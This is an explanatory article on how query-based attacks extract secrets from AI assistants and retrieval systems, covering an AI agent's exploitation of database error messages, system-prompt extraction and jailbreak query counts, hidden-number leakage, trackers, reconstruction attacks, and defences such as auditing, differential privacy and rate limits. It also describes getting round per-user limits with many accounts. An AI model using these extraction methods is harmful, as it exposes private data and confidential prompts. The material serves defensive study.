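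Support staff still need to find out what went wrong. GitLab's *Generation of error message containing sensitive information* suggests giving the user an error code and a request number, which staff can look up in the log. The person who typed `trem` would see something like "Error 4, request 81723", and `search_log` would appear only in the log.

Returning the same error code for every database failure is safest, because different replies can confirm an attacker's guess, as with the hospital's hidden `salary` column. MITRE advises against inconsistent messages for the same reason. It also tells developers to consider what an attacker could learn from the logs, and never to store passwords in them.

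Uninformative error messages would have hidden the clue that led CodeWall's agent to the flaw and left it with nothing to guide its 15 rounds. But an agent that suspected the flaw anyway could still have extracted the data, much more slowly, by watching which requests succeeded or how long each one took.

Lilli therefore needed its underlying flaw repaired, and the direct way to do that is to accept only requests whose field names are on a fixed list of approved names. The software would then have rejected the agent's altered field names before they reached the database. Requiring a login would have kept this agent out, but an employee with an account could still have exploited the flaw. CodeWall says that McKinsey had patched all the endpoints that lacked a login and blocked public access to the documentation by 2 March, and had fixed every reported issue before the post appeared.

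D'Angelo also recommends keeping system prompts in controlled configuration rather than in database rows that the application can edit. A refusal instruction in Lilli's prompt would not have affected this attack, because the agent reached the database without going through the model.

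## How many questions an attacker needs

By CodeWall's account, 15 rounds of error messages were enough to work out one of Lilli's database queries. Yao and colleagues' crawler asked 1,000 questions and still missed a third of a small document collection. The number of questions an attacker needs depends mainly on how much information is hidden and how much each answer reveals. Information theory measures both in bits, which can be used to calculate the minimum number of questions for any attacker.

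### Bits and faithful answers

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. If a question splits the remaining possibilities evenly, either answer rules out half of them. Twenty such answers can distinguish $2^{20}$ things, or about a million. Each such answer carries one bit, and a secret with $K$ equally likely values holds $\log_2 K$ bits.

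The questioner at the clinic wanted to know how many missed appointments move a patient down the waiting list. If every number from one to eight is equally likely, finding the answer takes three bits of information. Asking whether a patient with four missed appointments would move down halves the possibilities, which provides one bit, and two more questions that halve what remains identify the number. Asking about a patient with one missed appointment provides only 0.54 bits on average. A yes, which has a one in eight chance, provides all three bits, but a no rules out only one possibility and provides 0.19 bits.

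That average is the mutual information between the secret $S$ and the answer $Z$:

$$I(S;Z) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$$

$H(S)$ is the questioner's uncertainty before the answer, and $H(S \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty left afterwards. The difference is zero only if the answer is independent of the secret, meaning that the probability of each possible answer is the same whatever the secret is. The clinic's opening hours are independent of its rule on missed appointments, so asking about the hours does not help find the rule. A faithful answer about a patient's place on the list depends on the rule, because a different rule would put some patients in a different place. The assistant could stop the leak by giving everyone the same answer, but that answer would be wrong for some patients.

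Mutual information is an upper limit on what any reader could learn. A careless reader may learn less, as Klisura and Rios's questioner did when it dropped real columns that were still in the replies.

### Deriving the minimum

Suppose the secret has $K$ equally likely values and the attacker accepts a chance $\varepsilon$ of guessing wrong at the end. Let $C$ be the most bits that one answer can carry about the secret, whatever the questioner already knows. The minimum number of questions $N$ follows in three steps:

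1. **Uncertainty left after the questions.** The attacker starts with $\log_2 K$ bits of uncertainty. Each answer removes at most $C$ on average, so at least $\log_2 K - NC$ bits remain.
2. **Uncertainty a successful attacker can have.** Imagine a helper who knows the secret and fills in what the attacker lacks. The helper needs one bit at most to say whether the final guess is right. If it is wrong, which happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$, naming the true value takes at most $\log_2 K$ more bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore no more than $1 + \varepsilon \log_2 K$. This is a form of Fano's inequality.
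3. **Combining the two.** The amount in the first step cannot exceed the amount in the second, so $\log_2 K - NC \le 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 K$, which rearranges to

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{C}$$

A random ten-character code of lower-case letters and digits contains slightly more than 50 bits. For a 50-bit secret and an allowed error of 5 percent, the numerator is $0.95 \times 50 - 1 = 46.5$. If each answer can carry five bits, the attacker needs at least $46.5/5 = 9.3$ questions, which rounds up to ten. At half a bit per answer, the minimum is 93 questions.

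Real attacks usually need more questions than the minimum, because answers repeat information and few reveal as much as they could. Guessable secrets, such as the name of a clinic's patient table, need fewer questions than their size suggests. When secrets are not equally likely, $H(S)$ replaces $\log_2 K$ in the first step, and the minimum becomes $(H(S) - 1 - \varepsilon \log_2 K)/C$.

The words "whatever the questioner already knows" matter in the definition of $C$. Suppose a company's assistant holds a 100-bit file under one of eight equally likely project names, and returns it only to a user who gives the right name. The answer to a blind guess carries about 13 bits on average, mostly from the one-in-eight chance that it contains the file. But if the assistant will also reveal the name, the questioner can ask for that first (3 bits) and then for the file (100 bits), recovering all 103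 bits in two questions. Someone who set $C$ at 13, the most any answer could carry at the outset, would calculate a minimum of eight questions.

Unreliable answers carry less. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, give a formula for yes-or-no answers that are wrong with probability $\delta$. If the questioner expects a true yes with probability $p$, the answer carries

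$$H_b\big(\delta + (1-2\delta)p\big) - H_b(\delta), \qquad H_b(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

If one in ten answers is wrong, even a perfectly balanced yes-or-no question yields only 0.531 bits. The minimum number of questions needed to extract the 50-bit secret then rises from 47, with reliable answers, to 88.

### Query counts on seven models

In *Bits Leaked per Query* (October 2025), Kaneko and Baldwin tested whether real attacks follow such a law. They tried three kinds of attack on GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models: extracting a system prompt, jailbreaking, and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. The requests were openly hostile, so the query counts do not apply directly to permitted questions.

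Two of the three methods were adaptive. One adjusted a string of tokens at the end of the request according to the target's response, and the other had a language model rewrite the request after each refusal. The third method kept paraphrasing the original request without using the responses, so it was equivalent to a fixed list of questions. Each attack could send up to 2,000 queries. An extracted text counted as a success if its ROUGE-L overlap with the original text was at least 0.80.

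Kaneko and Baldwin also varied what the attacker could see. With answers alone, an attack took roughly a thousand queries. Adding token probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the model's reasoning reduced it to a few dozen, though elsewhere in the paper they say that showing both reduces the number of queries about tenfold.

They then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage per query, both on logarithmic scales. If doubling the leakage halves the number of queries, the points fall on a line with a slope of −1. The table gives the smallest p-value from each model's adaptive attacks, and a low p-value is evidence that the true slope is not −1.

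| Model | Slope, adaptive | Smallest p-value, adaptive | Slope, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | 0.978 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | 0.854 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.881 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.230 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.393 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.039 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.459 | 0.26 |

Kaneko and Baldwin write that no adaptive slope differs significantly from −1, but DeepSeek-R1's slope of −1.03 does at the usual threshold of 0.05. This is more a reporting error than a problem for the theory, because −1.03 is close to −1 and around 20 separate regressions are likely to produce one p-value this low by chance.

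The flat slopes for fixed questions are less informative than they look, because an attacker who never reads the responses needs the same number of queries however much the target reveals. The comparison shows that extra information helps only an attacker who uses it. How much follow-up questions help when the attacker sees ordinary answers remains unclear, because the adaptive methods also construct their requests differently from the paraphrasing.

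### Problems with the headline formula

Kaneko and Baldwin summarise their theory in a simpler formula. They say an attacker needs at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ queries, where $\varepsilon$ is the error and $I$ is the leakage per query. The formula fails in the simplest case, where the secret is a single yes or no, both equally likely, and the target answers truthfully. One question then reveals the secret with no error. But the answer carries one bit, so for an error of 1 percent the formula gives a minimum of $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ queries, or seven in practice.

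One step of Kaneko and Baldwin's proof is invalid. They show that a successful attacker's remaining uncertainty is less than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, and from this they conclude that the answers must have carried at least that many bits. The answers must carry the original uncertainty minus the remaining uncertainty. That difference can never exceed one bit for a yes-or-no secret.

The term $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ is relevant when answers are unreliable, because an attacker can repeat a question and take the majority answer, and the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of repetitions. Even then, the formula overstates the minimum number of answers. If each answer is independently wrong one time in ten, the majority of five answers is wrong only 0.86 percent of the time, but the formula gives a minimum of 13 answers for an error of 1 percent.

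For large secrets, the formula instead gives too low a minimum, because it ignores the size of the secret. With the 50-bit secret, 5 percent error and half a bit per answer, it gives a minimum of nine questions, compared with 93 from the derivation above. Kaneko and Baldwin derive essentially the same stronger bound for secrets with many possible values, but then simplify it to the headline formula. Their main theorem also uses the most information an answer can carry before the attacker has learned anything, which is the mistake in the project-name example.

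A separate problem with the experiment is that Kaneko and Baldwin estimate how much the target's output reveals about whether the attack succeeded, not about the hidden text. Success is a yes-or-no label, worth one bit at most. A reply that reveals half a system prompt counts as a failure, although the attacker has learned a great deal. The estimates therefore cannot serve as $C$ when calculating how many questions it takes to recover a whole prompt.

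Part of the neat slope may come from this choice of label. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the label contains 0.011 bits of information, and if one in 100 succeeds, it contains 0.081. Attacks that succeed more often need fewer queries, and this label also gives them higher leakage scores, whatever their replies reveal about the prompt. The rule that more leakage means fewer questions is sound because it follows from the derivation, but this experiment supports it less strongly than the slopes suggest.

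### Measuring leakage about the secret itself

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar et al., 2026) measured how much harmless replies reveal about a secret number. The researchers gave eight commercial models a random number and told them to keep it private. All eight refused to reveal it when asked. The researchers then made innocent requests, such as for a list of numbers of the same length, and trained a small model to guess the secret from the replies.

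A random two-digit number carries 6.64 bits of uncertainty. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, at most 0.54 bits remained after the attack, and the guesses were right every time. The models seem to leak the secret by avoiding it, even in replies that look independent of it. If a model keeps listing random numbers but never includes 47, an attacker has reason to suspect 47.

Adaptive questioning, in which each request depends on the digits already recovered, had mixed results for four-digit numbers. It raised the share of numbers recovered from Claude Opus 4.6 from 44 to 82 percent but lowered the share recovered from Gemini 3.1 Pro from 44 to 23 percent. Fairoze and colleagues do not explain the drop. An early wrong digit could have misled the later requests, much as early errors did when attackers moved through a knowledge graph.

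The wording of the confidentiality instruction mattered too. With Opus, 5 percent of digits were guessed correctly under a terse instruction, no better than chance, and 64 percent under a long, emphatic one. Adding stronger warnings to a prompt may make this kind of leak worse.

The attacker still has to know which model is in use and how long the secret is, and has to train the guesser on many examples from that model. The best figures come from the most revealing of 18 types of request. Open-ended requests leaked almost nothing, and two of the eight models leaked nothing detectable about numbers of four digits or more.

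### Choosing the most informative question

A questioner can reduce the number of questions by choosing each one for its expected information. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$, this is

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(y \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[H(y \mid S, q)\big]$$

The first term is how uncertain the questioner is about the answer. The second is how uncertain the questioner would still be if they knew the secret. A good question has an answer that is hard for the questioner to predict but would be easy for someone who knew the secret.

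*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which the questioner must identify a famous person and already knows he is a man born in the twentieth century. The values are in bits.

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the person were known | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the nineteenth century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
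| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The answer to the question about metal is nearly as unpredictable as the answer to the one about Europe, but it would hardly help to identify the person because it depends so little on who he is. If the target always answers correctly and consistently, the second term is zero, and the best yes-or-no question is the one that splits the possibilities most evenly. RAGCrawler's coverage planning applies the same idea to documents instead of bits.

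Choosing the most informative question at each step does not always produce the best series of questions. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) traces this greedy rule to the statistician Lindley and notes that a less informative early question sometimes makes much better ones possible later. In the project-name example, asking for the name yields three bits and guessing it yields 13, so a greedy questioner guesses. It keeps guessing after each failure and needs 4.5 questions on average, whereas a questioner that asks for the name first needs two.

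### How well language models choose

Many models choose questions poorly without help. Choudhury and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier on games of 20 Questions. GPT-4o identified 45 percent of the animals when it was simply asked for a good next question. It identified 93 percent when used with a program that sampled possible answers, discarded those that contradicted earlier replies, and calculated which of several proposed questions could be expected to give the most information.

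Two variations show where the improvement came from. When GPT-4o chose among the proposed questions itself instead of using the calculation, it identified 70 percent. When the program stopped discarding possibilities that contradicted earlier answers, success fell to 25 percent, below plain prompting. An attacker's questioner therefore needs both good questions and a reliable record of what earlier answers have ruled out.

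Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, had small open-weight models identify one of 40 cities, a secret of 5.32 bits, by asking questions. Halving the remaining cities each time would take five or six questions. The best model took 7.1 turns on average when it could see the remaining cities, but 14.9 when it could not. The second condition is closer to an attack, since an attacker seldom has a list of possible secrets. It is also harder, because the model did not know there were only 40 cities.

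Without the list, the same model considered between seven and eight questions per turn but asked the most informative one only a quarter of the time. The questions it asked yielded 0.43 bits on average, compared with 0.88 for the best ones it had considered.

Stronger models waste fewer questions. In the Battleship game that Grand and colleagues used, players ask yes-or-no questions about where ships are hidden. Llama 4 Scout wasted 18.5 percent of its questions on things it could already have worked out, and GPT-4o wasted 14.6 percent. Choosing questions by calculating how much information each was expected to give cut these shares to 0.2 and 1.2 percent. GPT-5 rarely asked such questions, and the calculation did not significantly improve its play. Better questions barely improved the two weaker models' aim until a program also worked out where to shoot.

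*GuessingGame* (2025), in which models ask free-form questions about a hidden object, found that an increase of one standard deviation in information per question was associated with a 43 percent shorter expected game. This is a correlation, and part of it may arise because stronger models both ask better questions and draw better conclusions from the answers.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test follow-up questions most directly in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*. They gave models a fixed number of questions and varied how many the models could ask at once. On logic puzzles and gene regulation problems, models often obtained more of the information they needed when they spread their questions over several turns. Klisura and Rios's experiment could not show this because it did not fix the number of questions. Spreading questions out did not always help. On school mathematics problems,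 models limited to one question per turn often stopped too early and guessed.

Models often stopped asking questions too early. They usually detected that something was missing but underestimated how much. In games of 20 Questions, their early questions removed most of the uncertainty, but their later ones often failed to separate the few similar possibilities that remained. An attacker might therefore quickly find out what kind of rule a system follows but use many questions trying to work out its exact details.

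Training can correct much of this for a particular task. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on dialogues in which a program chose each question by how much information it was expected to yield and recorded its beliefs after each answer. In one test, the model had to work out three hidden logic circuits from 18 questions. Training raised its success rate from 0 to 93 percent. In a word-guessing game, the average number of attempts fell from 32 to 3.4.

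The skill did not carry over to a type of task not included in the training. An attacker would probably have to train such a questioner on databases to use it against them, which is feasible because anyone can build practice targets with known schemas. A strong general model may need no such training. The newest models in these question-asking tests date from early 2026. GPT-5's results in Battleship suggest that an added calculation helps less as models improve.

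## Limiting what many answers reveal together

A questioner can combine answers that are each harmless to work out private information. Census offices and hospitals faced this problem decades before language models existed, because they publish totals and averages but must keep individual records private. Suppose a company's pay assistant answers questions about any group of at least three people. It reports that the eight engineers earn 640,000 in total and that the seven hired before 2020 earn 550,000. Both groups meet the minimum size, but subtracting the second total from the first shows that the newest engineer earns 90,000.

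In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), Denning and Schlorer describe two general remedies. The operator can refuse some questions, including otherwise harmless ones that would help someone work out a protected figure, or it can add noise to the data or the answers. They report that most studies up to the late 1970s had discouraging results, because every control seemed easy to get around, too restrictive or impractical.

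### Trackers

The pay assistant could also refuse questions about groups that include nearly everyone. If its database held only the eight engineers, this would block the question about seven of them. But in *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed that this stricter rule fails too.

Their example is an invented college with 12 employees, whose database answers questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the database refuses to give the total pay of that group. The questioner asks for four other totals, in thousands of dollars:

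| Group | Total pay |
|---|---|
| Men | 104 |
| Women | 90 |
| Men, plus female computer science professors | 119 |
| Women, plus female computer science professors | 90 |

The first two totals add up to 194 and count everyone once. The last two add up to 209 and count Dodd twice and everyone else once. The difference is Dodd's salary, $15,000. The fourth question is redundant here because Dodd is a woman, but it lets the same method work for a target of either sex.

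Denning and colleagues call the group "men" a general tracker, because the questioner can use it to work out any group total that the database withholds. In a database of $n$ people with a minimum group size of $k$, any group of between $2k$ and $n - 2k$ people can serve as a general tracker. To rule out such groups, the operator would have to set $k$ above $n/4$ and refuse all questions about groups smaller than a quarter of the staff. Denning and colleagues conclude that severe size limits make a database useless for statistics without making it secure. A tracker also need not look suspicious, since businesses routinely compare men's and women's pay.

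### Many answers with small errors

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003) that an operator cannot stop such subtraction just by making every answer slightly wrong if the questioner can ask many questions.

In their model, each of $n$ people has one secret bit, such as whether they earn more than 60,000. The questioner can name any group and ask how many of its members have a 1, and each answer is off by at most $E$. A questioner who asked about every possible group could then recover all but $4E$ of the bits. The proof is short:

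1. The questioner looks for any list of bits whose counts are all within $E$ of the answers. At least one exists, because the true list qualifies.
2. Consider the group of people whose true bit is 0. The true count is 0, so the answer is at most $E$, and the questioner's list can contain at most $2E$ ones for this group. It is therefore wrong about at most $2E$ of these people.
3. By the same argument, it is wrong about at most $2E$ of the people whose true bit is 1, which makes at most $4E$ mistakes in all.

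With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, a questioner who asked about every group would get at least 960 bits right, but asking that many questions is impossible in practice because 1,000 people form $2^{1000}$ groups. In Dinur and Nissim's better-known result, a questioner facing $n$ people needs only about $n(\log n)^2$ questions, each about a random group. If the errors are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, an efficient program can recover nearly all the bits.

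The square root comes from how random groups vary. Suppose a list of 10,000 people is wrong about 1,000 of them. A random group includes about half of those 1,000, and the group's true count typically differs from the count based on the list by at least $\sqrt{1000}/2 \approx 16$. If answers are never off by more than 2, one question will usually rule out the list, but if they can be off by 100, the list may be consistent with every answer.

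An error of 100 in 10,000 is only 1 percent, so a large database can remain useful even with enough noise to protect it. Real systems also let users define groups only by attributes such as department or hiring date, which makes the attack harder than in the theorem. But the operator must still account for the number of questions when choosing the amount of noise.

### Auditing past questions

Instead of adding noise, the pay assistant could record its answers and refuse any question that would complete a subtraction. Denning and Schlorer credit Fellegi with first suggesting such an audit, although without a practical method.

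For totals, a program can do this with linear algebra. It writes each question as a row of eight numbers, with a 1 for each engineer in the group and a 0 for everyone else. The question about all eight is $(1,1,1,1,1,1,1,1)$ and the question about the seven is $(1,1,1,1,1,1,1,0)$. Their difference, $(0,0,0,0,0,0,0,1)$, isolates one person, so the program refuses whichever question comes second. The same check would catch trackers.

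That refusal reveals nothing about pay, because the program looked only at who was in each group. Refusals based on the salaries can leak them. *Simulatable Auditing* (2005), by Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim, gives an example like this one. A user who knows that three engineers earn 240,000 in total asks for the highest of their salaries, which can't be below 80,000. If it is above 80,000, the program answers, because the user still can't tell who earns what. If it is exactly 80,000, all three must earn the same, so the program refuses, and the user can infer all three salaries from the refusal.

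The remedy is to base each decision about whether to answer only on the questions asked so far and the answers already given. The program must then refuse to name the highest salary, whatever that salary is, because one possible value would reveal what everyone earns. The user could have predicted this refusal, so they learn nothing from it. The drawback is that the program also refuses in the many cases where an answer would have been safe.

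An audit also has to cover all users together, because two colleagues could each ask one of the questions about the engineers and compare answers. For a chatbot that answers in prose, the program would need to work out what a reader could infer from everything the chatbot has written. *SAFENLIDB* trains models for a similar task, recognising unsafe sequences, but they make mistakes even in conversations of two or three questions.

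### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the answers, whatever the reader already knows. Take two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A randomised system $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

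A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. When $\delta$ is zero, no output can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with a person's record as without it. That factor is about 2.7 for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 22,000 for $\varepsilon = 10$. The term $\delta$ allows for rare failures and should be very small.

The pay assistant can meet this definition by adding random noise to each total. Suppose it counts any salary above 100,000 as 100,000, so adding or removing one person changes a total by at most $\Delta = 100{,}000$. It then draws noise $x$ from the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{-|x|/b}$, with $b = \Delta/\varepsilon$. A shift of at most $\Delta$ changes the density of the noisy total at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/b} = e^{\varepsilon}$.

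For $\varepsilon = 1$, the average error is 100,000. If the questioner subtracts one noisy total for the engineers from the other, the result has a standard deviation of 200,000 around the true 90,000, so the questioner learns very little about the newest engineer's pay. The noise also makes the totals for eight people nearly useless, but it would hardly matter in a total for 8,000 engineers.

Each answer uses up some privacy. Two answers with $\varepsilon = 1$ have a combined $\varepsilon$ of at most 2, because their factors multiply: $e^1 \times e^1 = e^2$. In general,

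$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_T$$

This matters because averaging repeated answers reduces the noise. If the questioner asked for each total 10,000 times and the assistant drew new noise every time, the questioner could use the averages to estimate the newest engineer's pay at 90,000, with a standard deviation of only 2,000. The total $\varepsilon$ would be 20,000, which gives almost no protection. The assistant could store its first answer and repeat it, but it might not recognise a reworded question.

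The operator therefore sets a privacy budget, which caps the total $\varepsilon$, and the assistant stops giving new answers when the budget is used up. With a budget of 1 spread over 100 questions, each answer gets $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and has an average error of 10 million. A company with 50,000 employees and a payroll of 4 billion could accept that error, but one with eight engineers could not.

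### Private answers from document collections

Most private RAG systems add randomness to the choice of words, because a random number cannot be added directly to a text answer. In the method of Koga and colleagues, the software divides the retrieved documents into groups and has the model propose the next word from each group separately. It then chooses the word from a noisy count of these votes. One document can change only one vote. To limit privacy loss, the software holds the vote only where the word proposed using the documents differs from the one the model would write without them.

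*From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) compares five such systems and finds that their published values of $\varepsilon$ mean different things. Koga and colleagues' value covers one answer, and their method mostly needs an $\varepsilon$ of at least 10 to do better than a model with no documents. Over 100 questions, that adds up to at least 1,000. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes releasing only a few keywords privately and having the model write its answer from those. According to Zhang, this method becomes useful at an $\varepsilon$ of about 2 per answer, or 200 over 100 questions by simple addition. More careful accounting reduces the total only to about 192, and at the higher values common in this field it saves almost nothing.

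*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each document its own privacy budget. The budget shrinks only when the system uses that document to answer a question, and the system stops using the document when the budget runs out. In the main tests, the system could use each document for only one question. In most cases, with a total $\varepsilon$ of 10, it answered sets of 100 unrelated questions more accurately than a model with no documents. Adding noise to each answer separately required a total $\varepsilon$ of more than 1,000 for similar accuracy. The language models in these tests were small and old, with at most seven billion parameters.

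Related questions are harder because they need the same documents. Wu and colleagues tested 400 questions in linked sequences. With a fixed relevance cut-off, only 17.6 percent of the retrieved documents were among the 50 most relevant, compared with 78.8 percent for one of the unrelated sets. Choosing a private cut-off for each question raised the figure for the linked questions to 40.7 percent. A repeated question may get a worse answer the second time, although the system can reuse its earlier answers without further loss of privacy. Zhang calculates that a document relevant to one question in four has an even chance of becoming unavailable after fewer than three questions.

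The third approach uses the whole privacy budget before anyone asks a question. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) sorts the documents into groups by keyword and has a language model rewrite each group as one new text. The model chooses each word using the combined scores of all documents in the group, and limits on those scores keep any one document from dominating. The system then answers only from the new texts, so questions use no more of the budget.

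The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Llama 3.1 8B. The rewritten collection has a total $\varepsilon$ of 10. The rival method adds noise to each answer, with an $\varepsilon$ of 10 per question, or about 10,000 in total for the first test.

| Test | Questions | No documents | Rewritten collection | Noise in each answer | Original documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented diseases | 1,000 | 0 | 61.3 | 48.9 | 86.2 |
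| Film recommendations | 500 | 43.6 | 54.1 | 56.8 | 70.8 |
| Quiz questions | 102 | 88.2 | 91.2 | 84.9 | 95.1 |

The rewritten collection did about as well as the rival or better, with a far smaller total. When Mori and colleagues limited the rival to a total of 20, it failed completely by 20 questions. Rewriting still lowered accuracy on the invented diseases by 25 percentage points.

Rewriting the documents also removed most of the patients' names. With the original documents, Llama revealed a full name 22 times in 1,000 ordinary questions, and 81 times in 100 questions that asked who had a particular disease. With the rewritten collection, those counts fell to averages of 2.4 and 1.

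### How strong the guarantees are

An $\varepsilon$ of 10 guarantees very little privacy by itself. Zhang shows that at $\varepsilon = 1$, if an attacker tries to tell whether a particular document is in the collection, the rate of correct detections can exceed the rate of false alarms by at most 46 percentage points. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit is 99.99 points, which allows almost perfect detection. Zhang, who also co-wrote *Private-RAG*, found no justification for the value of 10 in these papers except that the methods start to become useful there.

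Measured leaks are much smaller than the guarantee allows. Wu and colleagues tried to detect documents by asking 30 questions about each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored about 0.6 on the unprotected system and 0.5 on the private ones. These results cover only one rather weak attack, and a better one might reveal more within the same guarantee.

Mori and colleagues' $\delta$ of 0.001 is also large. A system that published each record in full with a probability of one in 1,000 would satisfy the definition, and it would expose about ten records in a collection of 10,000.

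Displaying sources can also undo the protection. Zhang points out that the guarantees of Wu and colleagues' system and similar ones cover only the answers. If the assistant shows the documents it retrieved, as many do to let users check the answer, the noise in the answer's wording does not protect those documents.

### Facts repeated in many records

Differential privacy hides what depends on one record. If the clinic has 20 notes about one patient and the system protects each note with an $\varepsilon$ of 10, the patient's $\varepsilon$ is $20 \times 10 = 200$, which is a much weaker guarantee. Zhang notes that the formal guarantee can disappear with even fewer documents. With an $\varepsilon$ of 10 and a $\delta$ of 0.0001 per document, the general formula gives a patient with two documents a $\delta$ of about 2.2. Since $\delta$ is a limit on a probability, a value above 1 guarantees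 nothing. The operator can avoid this by merging each patient's notes into one document, but must know which notes belong to which patient.

The method protects rare cases but deliberately leaves facts that appear in many people's records unprotected, because users need this common knowledge. In Mori and colleagues' test with a small Phi-4 model, the rewritten collection yielded the right disease 0.7 percent of the time when at most 30 documents named it, 25.8 percent for 30 to 60 documents, and 79.1 percent for more than 150.

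A company worried about piracy may want to protect exactly that common knowledge. If a repair procedure appears in 200 service reports, a private system can reveal it to everyone who asks without breaking its guarantee. A private system would also reveal the clinic's rule on missed appointments, since the rule affects many patients.

A schema is an extreme case because it doesn't depend on any one record. The pay database has a `salary` column whether or not it includes the newest engineer. A text-to-SQL system could add noise to every total and still print the column's name in every query, so operators need schema filtering as well. Adding noise to totals doesn't protect a system prompt either, since the prompt is not a record in the database.

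### Thresholds, filters and summaries

Most practical defences for RAG systems have no mathematical guarantee. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, presented at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026, tests four of them against six attacks. The test collections contain medical dialogues, Enron emails, and texts about Harry Potter and Pokémon.

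One defence is a similarity threshold, which drops any passage not close enough in meaning to the question. The next table shows the percentage of fetched passages that were new to the attacker, averaged over the four collections. CopyBreak is a later version of RAG-Thief, and the random attack aims each question at a random point in the space of meanings.

| Attack | No threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
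| DGEA | 60.9 | 24.0 |
| Random | 56.9 | 28.7 |
| CopyBreak | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| IKEA | 24.5 | 31.3 |

The threshold more than halved DGEA's score, because that attack uses strings of tokens that don't resemble real questions. IKEA uses natural questions, and its score went up. The paper doesn't explain the increase, but IKEA changes the subject when an answer isn't useful, so the filter may have led it to new material.

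IKEA's 24.5 percent is also far below the 61 to 87 percent that Wang and colleagues, who developed the attack, reported on three collections. The two studies used different retrieval software and partly different data, but the gap is large enough to suggest that IKEA's earlier scores depended on the setup.

With the similarity threshold set at 0.5 or higher, almost all attacks retrieved next to nothing. But recall, the share of relevant passages that the system still finds, also fell steeply as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7. The benchmark plots this fall without giving exact figures, and it does not measure how the other defences affect ordinary answers.

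As in Wang and colleagues' tests, a filter that looked for bad intent in the questions blocked most attacks but not IKEA. The two defences aimed at the output did not check the finished text but instructed the model either not to reveal private content or to summarise. In a test on Vietnamese medical questions, summarising cut the word overlap between DGEA's answers and the retrieved passages from 99 to 13 percent, while the share of new passages fetched stayed about the same, at 39.5 and 41 percent. Summarising reduced copying, but the private passages still reached the model's input and could shape its summary.

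The benchmark also tests SAGE, which rewrites the whole collection in advance but, unlike Mori and colleagues' method, has no formal guarantee. VAGUE-GATE rewords only the sensitive parts of the retrieved passages before the model reads them. The table shows how similar in meaning the answers were to the retrieved passages, as a score out of 100 averaged over all attacks on the Harry Potter and Pokémon collections.

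| Defence | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|
| Instruction not to reveal | 82.1 |
| VAGUE-GATE | 75.5 |
| Instruction to summarise | 60.8 |
| SAGE | 53.1 |

SAGE's score may reflect little more than a shared subject. Wang and colleagues got a score of 58 from a model with no access to the collection, though the two scores are not strictly comparable. Rewriting is also expensive for large collections. According to the benchmark, it costs about $218 for 112,000 medical dialogues and $6,097 for 517,000 emails, and each collection takes more than ten days to process.

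### Question limits, many accounts and slow attackers

An operator can also limit how many questions each user may ask, which caps the total number of bits the answers can reveal to that user. If the clinic allowed 50 questions a day, Yao and colleagues' crawler, which asked 1,000, would need 20 days.

A daily limit only slows such an attacker down, and a document collection or a schema is usually still useful after three weeks. A limit on the total number of questions would stop a patient attacker with one account. It would also lock out honest users, because a doctor who asks 20 questions a day would reach a limit of 1,000 in less than two months.

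With 20 accounts, the attacker could finish in one day under the daily limit, and could also get around a limit on the total. The attacker can divide the subjects between the accounts so that no account's questions stand out. Privacy budgets set per user have the same weakness, since an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for each user becomes 20 for someone who controls 20 accounts. Creating many accounts is harder when each requires a staff login, a verified identity or a payment, so limits work better for an internal assistant than for a public chatbot.

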